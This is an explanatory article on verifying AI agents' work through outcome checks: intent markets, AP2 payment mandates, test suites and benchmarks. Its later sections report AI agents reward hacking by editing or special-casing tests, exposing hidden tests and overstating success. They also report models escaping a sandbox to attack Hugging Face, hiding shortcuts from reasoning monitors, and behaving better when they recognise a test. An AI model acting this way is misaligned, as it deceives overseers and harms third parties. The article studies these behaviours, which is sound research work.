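Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes. If three solver firms arranged by private message to hold back their bids, they would have made one, even if every trade met its limit price. The law is much less clear about programs that learn on their own to keep prices high, or that bid alike because they share a model.

Regulators have started to pressure companies anyway. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Keppo and colleagues point to the department's case against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. That case focused on competitors sharing data, which investigators can prove without explaining how an algorithm chose a price.

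It may also be hard to decide whom to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices and did the most to keep market prices high, but it earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which charged slightly less and took its customers. A rule that punished only the seller leading prices up would miss the sellers that profited most.

Anyone investigating collusion among solvers would first have to identify the firms. CoW DAO knows something about the solvers it has approved. But on UniswapX, anyone with a blockchain address can fill an order once the exclusive period ends, so the only public trace of a colluding group might be a set of anonymous addresses.

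## Where do AI agents already work to checked outcomes?

In the sale of 1 ETH, the constraint is a number, and a smart contract checks it. People also give AI agents work with checkable results outside blockchain trading, where the constraint may be a shopping budget, a set of software tests or the contents of a database.

| Task | What the principal states | Who checks | When |
|---|---|---|---|
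| Selling ETH on CoW Protocol | A minimum price | A smart contract | During settlement |
| Buying something through an agent while away | Conditions on the order and the payment | The shop and the payment provider | Before payment |
| Changing a program | Tests the program must pass | Software that runs the tests | Before the change goes into use |
| Serving a customer in the benchmark τ-bench | A request in conversation | A scoring program with a target database | After the agent finishes |

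### A signed shopping budget

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets rules for purchases that an AI agent makes for a user. If the user is present, they approve the finished order. If they are away, they sign constraints in advance, and the agent may place any order that meets them. These signed constraints, called open mandates, serve the same purpose as an intent.

One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a user who wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, near the main stage, for no more than $1,000. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how such a purchase works:

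1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists conditions on what it may buy, and the payment mandate sets the budget and the permitted means of payment.
2. The agent repeats the request back to the user, who approves and signs the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved. The mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
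3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent puts together an order. The shop signs it to show that it will supply those tickets at that price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this particular order. Each contains a hash, a short code calculated from the order's contents, so nobody can change the order afterwards without the codes ceasing to match.
5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment against the payment mandate and releases a payment credential.
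6. The shop checks that the hash matches the order it signed, then evaluates each condition in the checkout mandate. If any of them fails, it returns an error and doesn't complete the sale.

For the tickets, the conditions might be:

- concert = the one the user named
- number of tickets = 2
- seats in section A, B or C
- total ≤ $1,000

The third condition is how the agent interpreted "near the main stage". AP2 lets developers add new types of condition, but each one needs an exact evaluation procedure, and "near" has none until someone decides which sections count. The protocol doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants. If a shop is unsure whether it can meet the request, for instance because the user hasn't named a specific product, it can ask the user to come back and confirm.

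AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking, even when a shop uses a language model to talk to customers. A test cited in *Toward Web 4.0* offers some support for this approach. The language model agents in the tested system were supposed to verify each other's identity, but they occasionally agreed to skip the step.

### What the shop's check leaves out

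The shop checks the terms of an order, but the tickets still have to arrive and admit the user to the concert. AP2 has no equivalent of atomic settlement, so the user pays on the shop's promise to deliver. If the shop breaks that promise, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what everyone agreed to, but the protocol leaves dispute handling to others.

The shop is also a party to the sale, whereas a settlement contract has no stake in the trade. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how AP2 fits into a wider protocol for online shopping, says the checkout mandate "protects business". A shop has good reason to reject an order that breaks the user's conditions, because it might lose a later dispute, but no reason to object when the user could have got the same tickets for less elsewhere. AP2 doesn't require shops to compete for the order, so getting a price below $1,000 depends on how well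 the agent searches.

AP2 can hide the user's budget from the shop, which is an advantage over intent markets such as CoW Protocol, where solvers can see the user's limit price. The budget can go in the payment mandate, which the agent sends to payment companies instead of the shop. This advantage disappears if the shop also handles its own payments, which AP2 allows.

An agent could also use one mandate twice. Two shops might each check the same $1,000 mandate, find it valid and sell the user a ticket. AP2 prohibits an agent from presenting a mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, but neither shop would know about the other's sale. The payment provider could more easily notice, since it has to approve both sales. A settlement contract avoids the problem by recording which orders solvers have already filled.

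Even a spending limit written in code can fail. *Toward Web 4.0* describes an audit by the security firm Quantstamp of a blockchain account that issued temporary keys with spending limits, the sort of key a user might give an agent. Quantstamp found that certain sequences of calls could drain the account despite the limits. Another error gave all the keys the same permissions.

### How far agent payments have got

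Google launched AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. Google says version 0.2 introduced payments with the user absent. FARIGATE, whose software verifies AP2 mandates, says descriptions of the first version refer to separate Intent, Cart and Payment mandates, which version 0.2 replaced with open and closed ones.

Google also gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for standards that replace passwords. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the announcement to 28 April 2026. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments working group. The Alliance is using AP2 as a starting point alongside Verifiable Intent, a system Mastercard developed with Google to record what a user authorised. AP2's documentation was still at version 0.2 in August 2026.

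AP2 has several rivals. AI Native Playbook's *The Future* lists the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe launched in September 2025, and the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa launched that October. a16z crypto's *'Open Agentic Commerce' and the end of ads* favours more open systems, in which agents can pay any seller without prior approval, and names Coinbase's x402 and a protocol from Tempo and Stripe as leading candidates. Not all of these compete directly with AP2, which provides sample code for paying through x402.

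None of this helps if a shop refuses to deal with the agent. *Who Gets Paid When AI Does the Shopping?* (Immerman and Rodriguez, 2026) reported that Amazon banned the shopping agent Muse in September 2026, while Shopify welcomed it. *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents* (Renbarger, 2026) reported plenty of enthusiasm at an industry conference that month, but also recognition that it was "still early days" for letting AI make financial decisions.

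### Software that has to pass its tests

Programmers used outcome constraints long before shoppers did. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test suite may contain thousands of tests, and a team can refuse any change that makes one fail, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it.

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, gives an AI agent a real bug report and the code of the project it came from. The agent's change must make certain failing tests pass and must not break tests that already passed. Without the second requirement, an agent could fix the bug by removing the feature that contained it.

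Porting a program to another programming language is especially well suited to checked outcomes, because the old version already shows what the new one should do. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described using AI to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the language Rust. Bun's tests are mostly JavaScript and TypeScript files that run on Bun itself, so the same tests can check both versions without being translated.

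Passing the tests doesn't prove that two versions of a program are equivalent. The new one could be slower, harder to maintain or wrong in a case nobody tested, and an agent might find a way to pass without doing the work. But a test suite usually reflects years of decisions about what the program should do, and it covers many bugs that earlier users found. A shopper who types one sentence gives an agent much less information about what they want.

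### Benchmarks that inspect the final state

τ-bench, which the AI company Sierra introduced in 2024, tests agents as customer service staff for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent can look up and change records in a database and has to follow a written policy. At the end, a scoring program compares the database with a target that the agent never sees, and checks that the agent gave the customer any information they needed.

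Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle and keep a toaster. In the target database, the kettle is marked for return and everything else is unchanged. An agent would fail if it returned both items, or if it returned only the kettle but also cancelled another customer's order. The predicate for the ETH sale would not detect a side effect like that cancellation.

This thorough check is possible because the designers chose tasks with one correct result and worked it out beforehand. A real shop doesn't know in advance what its database should look like afterward. The comparison also doesn't check how the agent reached the result. If the policy requires the agent to ask before processing a return, an agent that returned the kettle without asking would still leave the right records.

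τ-bench also measures consistency, using the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.9, eight in a row succeed with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4o completed fewer than half the tasks, and fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks in all eight attempts.

Scores on this sort of benchmark have risen quickly. Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI* reports that on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites, the best agents' score rose from 14 per cent in the original 2023 results to about 64 to 67 per cent in autumn 2025. People scored 78 per cent. Newer models have come out since, so these figures are better evidence of the trend than of what agents can do now.

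### From a sentence to a constraint

Benchmark designers write the constraints themselves, and traders on CoW Protocol enter each token and amount in a form. But when a user tells an agent what they want in ordinary language, a person or program has to turn the request into conditions that software can evaluate.

*Toward Web 4.0* writes this step as a function

I : NL → 2^Constraint

which takes a request in natural language and returns a set of constraints. Each constraint is true or false of the state after execution. (For the ETH sale, the user's starting balance would have to go into the constraint as a fixed number, because the function looks only at the final state.)

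A user with 3 ETH might tell an agent, "sell my ETH for about two thousand dollars this afternoon". The agent has to decide whether to sell all of it and whether $2,000 is the price of each ETH or the total. It also has to choose a dollar token, a minimum that still counts as "about" $2,000, and a time when the afternoon ends. It can misread what the user said, or fill in what they left out with a value they wouldn't have chosen. As a16z crypto's *Agency by design* puts it, outcomes start to depend on "the agent's interpretation of user intent".

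AP2's trusted surface is a partial safeguard. If the agent says "$100" in conversation but writes $1,000 in the mandate, the user can see the real figure before signing. A missing condition is harder to notice. Someone who reads "two tickets, section A, B or C, up to $1,000" may not realise that the mandate allows any night of the tour.

According to *Toward Web 4.0*, a fully verified system would have to translate the request, find a way to carry it out and prove that the result met the original request. No existing system covers more than one of those steps. The four proposed Ethereum standards for intents, including one that accepts requests in natural language, were all still drafts.

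### How often do checkers get it wrong?

*Auditable LLM Arbiter for DeFi Security*, by Yao, Jagannath and colleagues, tests software that catches bad translations by comparing the finished transaction with the user's original words. The paper was written for a workshop at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. In its example, a user asks for at least 0.50 WETH, but the transaction sets the minimum at 0.48. The transaction passes every check on the blockchain, and the user can lose up to 0.02 WETH.

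Yao and colleagues blame a faulty or malicious solver for the error. On CoW Protocol, a solver can't lower a minimum the user has signed, so the danger there comes from the software that writes the order before the user signs it.

The test set started with 6,000 real transactions from CoW Protocol, Uniswap and the lending service Compound. A language model wrote a request to match each one. Faulty versions were then made with, for example, a different token, a looser price limit or an address under sanctions. After filtering, the set contained 18,000 pairs of requests and transactions, a quarter of which matched.

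Their checker, Arbiter, first extracts the tokens, amounts and deadlines from the request. Ordinary code checks whatever it can, such as addresses and number formats, while GPT-4o handles questions that depend on meaning. Arbiter rejects the transaction immediately if a critical check fails. These are the percentages of wrong decisions:

| Checker | Compound | CoW Protocol | Uniswap |
|---|---|---|---|
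| Arbiter | 2.6 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o with one prompt | 35.7 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| Ordinary code only | 55.9 | 16.9 | 33.9 |

Because three-quarters of the pairs are faulty, a checker that rejected everything would be wrong only 25 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was wrong more often than that on all three services. Prompting it to reason in five steps, or taking a vote among several of its answers, did not bring its error rate below 25 per cent. Yao and colleagues explain that it made mistakes about addresses and decimal places, then built on them in later steps. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would probably do better on its own.

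Arbiter could raise many false alarms despite its low error rates. On CoW Protocol it rejected 9.4 per cent of good orders. Suppose that in real use 10 orders in 1,000 are faulty. Arbiter would catch almost all of those 10, but it would also reject about 93 of the 990 good ones. Users who got nine false warnings for every real one might learn to click past them all, as the user in the AAVE trade clicked past a correct warning.

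Wording also affected Arbiter's error rate. Yao and colleagues rewrote 500 Compound requests in four styles without changing any token or number. Arbiter was wrong on 3 per cent of short commands, 5.4 per cent of requests mixing Chinese and English, 6 per cent of long descriptions and 9 per cent of bulleted lists.

These error rates are for checking, and translation is probably harder. The language model that wrote the requests had to copy every number from the transaction, so a typical request gives an exact amount and fee limit. No request in the test gave an approximate amount, such as "sell for about two thousand dollars". The same researchers designed the faults and the checks, which may have made the faults easier to catch than a real attack or an agent's mistake.

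Another difficulty is that some of the faulty pairs go beyond checking whether the transaction matches what the user asked for. In one, the user asks to withdraw a sum from Compound and "skip slippage checks", and the correct answer is to reject the transaction because the request itself looks dangerous, which may be good advice.

### A gate before each action

Haryanto's paper for a workshop at the 2026 AAAI conference on AI proposes, but doesn't test, a similar mixture of code and language models for work inside organisations. Someone with authority, such as a finance director or senior doctor, writes a mandate that the agent can't change. The mandate contains a goal in plain language, exact conditions, guidance for borderline cases, an expiry date and the name of a person to consult when a decision falls outside the agent's authority.

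One of Haryanto's examples is an agent that may recommend spending only if the company has enough cash for at least six months. Suppose the company has $1.2 million, spends $190,000 a month and is considering a new employee who would cost $15,000 a month. The agent submits the proposal and its evidence to a component called the enforcer, where ordinary code divides $1.2 million by $190,000, gets 6.3 months and approves. But after the hire, the cash would last only 5.9 months, so the mandate has to specify whether to calculate the six months before or after the new expense.

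If the code approves, a second language model compares the proposal with the written guidance, such as an instruction not to rely on optimistic forecasts when cash is tight. This model can block an action the code has allowed, but it can't override the code's refusals. Yao and colleagues' results give some support to running the code first, since GPT-4o was least reliable on the details that code handles well. In Haryanto's text, the second model can reject an action outright, but the accompanying algorithm sends every action the model doesn't allow to a person.

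The enforcer checks each action before it happens, whereas a settlement contract can let the solver's route run and then undo it. A company can't undo a hire so easily. Because the facts can change between the check and the action, the design records which evidence supports each recommendation and withdraws the recommendation when that evidence changes. The enforcer can't detect that a figure in the accounts was wrong to begin with.

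### Requests that pass through several agents

A request may go through several agents. A personal assistant might pass a trip to a travel-planning agent, which passes the hotel booking to another agent. If each agent receives only the previous agent's summary, a $1,000 limit could become "a moderate budget" and then disappear.

In *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this gradual change "drift". They distinguish an action that breaks a stated condition from a missing safeguard, such as a consent check that never ran. An auditor can find a $1,200 booking by comparing it with the limit, but needs a list of required checks to find a missing one.

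They recommend attaching the conditions to the request as early as possible, passing them along unchanged, and checking them again at the final step, where no agent can bypass the check. Encrypting the connections between agents isn't enough, because a dishonest agent in the middle can read and rewrite whatever it receives. An intent on a single blockchain already works as they recommend, since the contract checks the same message the user signed. AP2 does this for one shopping agent, but version 0.2 doesn't cover an agent that delegates to another.

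The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Its four writers work at Huawei. It lists threats and requirements but doesn't define a protocol, and it expires on 24 December 2026 unless the writers renew it.

### UniswapX as a model for shopping

In November 2026, the venture capital firm a16z crypto argued in *Building networks for agents* that intent markets could be a model for agent commerce in general. According to Basis Desk's *A16z Crypto Unveils AI Agent Network Blueprint* (2026), a language model would turn a conversation into a structured intent, and suppliers would compete to fulfil it, much as solvers compete on UniswapX. The firm suggests uses including travel, corporate purchasing and computer hardware.

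The firm has money at stake because its parent, Andreessen Horowitz, led an investment in the company behind Uniswap in 2020. The firm had also just widened its newest fund beyond crypto and renamed itself a16z Frontier, according to cdixon (2026), in *a16z Frontier*. These interests don't make its argument wrong, and it acknowledges that such networks would need ways to verify an agent's authority to spend, enforce commitments and settle disputes. AP2 addresses the authority to spend and provides evidence for settling disputes.

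The proposed source of income is more worrying, because the platform could ask a user for a maximum budget, collect offers from suppliers and keep the difference between the budget and the best offer. If the user agrees to pay up to $1,000 for two tickets and the best offer is $700, the platform could keep $300. On CoW Protocol, solvers compete partly by giving the user more of the surplus. Here the platform would run the auction and keep the surplus, however hard the suppliers competed.

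The platform's own language model would also turn the user's words into the budget. If a user said "I'd like to stay around $700, but I really want to go", the platform would earn more by writing down $1,000 than $700. The user would see the figure before signing, but might well accept it as a sensible ceiling, assuming the agent was looking for the lowest price. a16z crypto says people will use these networks only if they can see how agents choose the winning offer. It would be at least as important for this user to know that the platform keeps any of the $1,000 that the agent doesn't spend.

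## What do AI agents do when only the outcome is checked?

An AI agent that has to pass a set of tests may use any method that passes them, just as a solver may use any route that pays the user at least 1,990 USDC. Sometimes the easiest method isn't what the principal intended. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system passes a test without doing what the test's designer wanted to measure.

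Reward hacking can happen within a single task, when an agent searching for any result that passes the test finds a bad one. It can also build up over many tasks, because training that rewards passing results makes a model more likely to repeat whatever passed. A stricter test can block a bad result in one task, but a model that has learned to aim at passing tests will still do so in the next task.

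### Searching for any passing result

Suppose an agent tries one idea after another until something passes. On each try, let g be the chance of finding a genuine solution and h the chance of finding a false one that still passes. The share of passing results that are false is then

h / (g + h)

If g is 20 per cent and h is 1 per cent, one passing result in 21 is false. On a harder task, where g is also 1 per cent, half of the passing results are false. The same test therefore gives less protection as tasks get harder, even if the agent is no more likely to cheat.

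*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured the extreme case, in which no genuine solution exists. It used a language model to alter the tests for 349 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench and 103 shorter programming problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, so that they conflicted with the written request. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong, so the tests might require a function that doubles numbers to turn 2 into 5. In the "conflicting" version, the model keeps the correct test and adds a contradictory one, so the function would have to turn 2 into both 4 and 5.

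Agents had instructions to prioritize the written request, and to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. Any result that passed the tests had to be a cheat, so nobody had to judge the agent's motives.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off bug-fixing tasks, where one test contradicts the request, and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, where two tests contradict each other. Part of the difference may be honest confusion. A programmer could reasonably suppose that a test is right and the request is out of date, but not that two contradictory tests are both right. On the one-off version of the shorter problems, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9 per cent of the time.

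These rates don't show how often agents cheat when an honest solution is available. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a study of real programming sessions by the research organisation Transluce. Agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and in nearly 2 per cent of one set of sessions this behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

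Rogero also reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at bug-fixing tasks. The reviewing model judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, Claude had looked up a known fix instead of working one out. Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the principal wants. A company with a broken program would probably be happy with a copied fix that works, but a researcher measuring Claude's skill would learn very little from it.

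### What instructions change

Zhong and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on the shorter problems with conflicting tests. When the instructions only asked agents to follow the request and leave the test files alone, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. When the strictest set told them to stop if they found a flawed test and not to shape their code around the tests, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 per cent and o3's to 33 per cent.

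Wording made less difference on the longer bug-fixing tasks. For two of the three models below, an explicit way to hand the task back to a person made much more:

| Model | Looser instructions | Strict instructions | Strict, with the option to hand back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | – | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | A much smaller fall |

The option gives an agent something acceptable to do when it can't find a good result. A solver always has such an option, because it can decline to bid and let the order expire, but an agent that has to keep trying does not. Across all the models, letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the pass rate on ordinary bug-fixing tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, but also raised cheating on the conflicting ones from 33 to 38 per cent.

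General appeals to behave well seem to be less effective. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes models exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models showed that they knew users wouldn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked about it.

METR also tried several wordings of one task. Rogero reproduces the results:

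| Wording | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| Added "Please do not cheat" | 80% |
| Added a request to use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Added "Please do not reward hack" | 70% |
| Added that the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of five, so METR may have made as few as 20 attempts with each wording, and the differences between wordings could be due to chance. But none of the wordings came close to stopping the behaviour.

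Like outcome constraints, instructions can only rule out what their writer has thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds automatically detectable exploits to ordinary computing tasks, partly to test whether instructions can prevent exploits that they don't mention.

### Hiding and locking the tests

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access was most effective against cheating by models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including writing code that treated the tested inputs as special cases, which read-only access doesn't prevent.

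A hidden test works like a secret reserve price in a solver auction, because an agent that can't see the threshold can't aim just above it. Both work only if they stay secret. According to Rogero, METR found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had exposed a hidden set of tests in one task and extracted hidden code describing the expected answer in another.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model had the highest cheating rate of any public model METR had tested. METR estimates how long a task a model can handle, measured in hours of human work. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating, and METR considered none of the figures reliable.

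A stricter test may also shift the damage to something the test doesn't check. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Harm to another company didn't lower the score because it covered only the answers, much as a limit price covers only the user's own tokens. Rogero argues that agents often escalate like this when someone blocks an easier way to cheat.

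### Training a model to aim at its grader

Developers train agents on checkable tasks with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program called a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader passes false results, training strengthens the behaviour that produced them. It may also teach the model a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

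This strategy is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences.

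They trained these beliefs into the models because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as part of a test. They then gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour. They rated a model as more "reward-seeking" the more its behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, which included no safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. It broke the promise this often:

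| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the later version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the earlier version did. Further training had made its honesty depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward.

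The researchers' other tests count against another possible explanation, that later versions were just better at absorbing what they read. On 14 sets of coding tasks, they taught the models that different people or graders preferred particular habits, such as using double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, but their choices between parties other than the grader changed little. The trend was stronger on some tasks than others. All the versions came from one run without safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would behave.

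Reward hacking seems to encourage this tendency. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with versions that others had trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the versions trained to cheat shifted by 86.

Rogero describes research by Anthropic in which models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Anthropic had more success telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed, so that hacking no longer meant disobeying instructions. That method also has known gaps, and it doesn't make the results obtained by hacking any more useful.

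### When a penalty reached the model's reasoning

A developer who looked for plans to cheat in the reasoning that many models write before they act would miss some cases. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the model acted for the grader without writing about it.

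A developer might also want to penalise the plans found in this reasoning. Google did this by accident in a small training run, when it applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61 per cent. But signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

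Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that their number grew in line with the signs of hacking:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but a developer who looked only at the hacking-related terms would have thought the penalty was working.

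In a similar run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests the penalty caused the change, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in other models.

The likely reason is that the model could avoid the penalty by either giving up the shortcut or not writing about it, and only the second option kept the higher score. Once the reasoning affects the score, it becomes another outcome for the model to satisfy. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

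Developers can still read the model's reasoning without scoring it. But if they keep changing the training until a monitor reports fewer plans to cheat, they may put the same kind of pressure on the model as scoring would, though weaker.

Monitoring is also difficult when nobody penalises the agent's reasoning. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models look for cheating in records of successful attempts at their impossible tasks. The models caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the shorter problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the bug-fixing tasks, where cheating agents sometimes gave plausible technical excuses.

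Meta's HackBench is a harder search task, in which models must find the exact cheating command in records of agents doing research. According to 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, it contains 169 records, typically more than a million characters long, with a median of one cheating command in each. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheating and false alarms. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

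### Do newer models cheat less?

Some AI agents cheat, at least on published tests. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of how models behave on safety tests. The company's reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). It counts three behaviors as reward hacking: tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal, and crossing boundaries. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

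These are some of the results, from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, so capability doesn't make frequent reward hacking unavoidable. Earlier evidence was mixed. Rogero notes that more capable models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*, except within the Claude family, but less in another benchmark, SpecBench.

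A low rate on one test may not carry over to another. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a different benchmark Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of attempts and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent, although Gray Swan reports the same rate for both. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was easy to miss. The numbers in its descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and peralice at first took the grader's warnings for false alarms.

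In one task built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts. After peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the effect is general, a model that recognises Gray Swan's scenarios as tests could cheat less in them than in real use.

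*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review by an AI commentator, raises similar doubts about GPT-6.2 Astra. It describes the model as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is an impression from using the model and reading other people's reports, not a measurement. Still, Højmark and colleagues' work shows that a low cheating rate can't rule this out, because a model that aims at its grader will behave well wherever it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

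### Fining a solver and penalising a model

A solver that pays the user 1,990 USDC when it could pay 2,004 is using the freedom its constraint leaves, and so is an agent that writes code only for the tested cases. But a solver is a business, so CoW DAO can make it refund a user, take its bond or bar it from future auctions. An agent has no money to lose, so the closest equivalent penalty is a lower score during training.

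Suppose a passing result scores 1, a failure scores 0 and a detected hack scores −k. If the grader detects a hack with probability q, the hack's average score is

(1 − q) − qk

Let p be the chance that honest work passes. Training favours a hack when the hack's average score is above p. On a hard task with p = 0.1, a hack that the grader catches half the time averages 0.5 without a penalty, so training favours it. With a penalty of k = 1 for being caught, it averages 0, so training favours honest work.

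But with the same penalty, a hack that the grader catches only one time in ten still earns an average reward of 0.8. Training would then favour the hack that is harder to detect, much as Google's run favoured shortcuts that the model didn't mention.

Solvers have the same reason as agents to prefer misconduct that nobody will notice. However, each solver's trades leave a public record, so the user can still get a refund if someone notices the misconduct later. Lowering an agent's training score doesn't compensate anyone, and it comes too late to prevent a hack that the agent commits while working for a user.

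Barring an agent is also less effective than barring a solver. If CoW DAO removes one solver, a rival with different software can fill the order, but if a company replaces an agent with another copy of the same model, the new agent will have the same tendencies. A fine would make more sense for the business that supplies the agent, since it has money to lose and can change the model or the tests.

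## When could outcome checks govern open-ended AI work?

The sale of 1 ETH suits an outcome check unusually well. Seven features of the trade make the check work, and most jobs people might give an AI agent have only some of them.

### What makes a token swap easy to check

- The relevant state is visible. The settlement contract reads the result directly from the ledger.
- Failure is reversible. If the payment is too small, the whole transaction fails and the user keeps the ETH.
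- Value has a common unit. A result of 2,004 USDC is better than one of 1,997, and there is nothing else to weigh against the difference.
- Side effects are few. The protocol can move only the tokens that the user has signed an order to sell.
- Checking is cheap. It takes one comparison, however long the solver searched for a route.
- Solvers are independent. One that misses a good route, or holds back, can lose the order to another.
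- Solvers have something to lose. CoW DAO can demand a refund, take a bond or bar a solver from auctions.

These conditions cover only the check. Writing a good constraint is a separate problem, and it gets harder as the work becomes less like a trade. The $50.4 million order for AAVE met most of the conditions, but the user still lost almost everything because the signed minimum was far too low.

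Some of the conditions can make up for the absence of others. It matters less whether a solver can pay compensation if every mistake is reversible, for instance. Here is how three other kinds of work compare:

| Condition | Machine-checked proof | Booking a trip | Freelance project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible state | Yes | Terms yes, quality no | Files yes, quality only to a skilled eye |
| Reversible failure | Yes | Until the cancellation deadline | Mostly, apart from lost time |
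| Common unit of value | Hardly needed | Only for the price | Only for the price |
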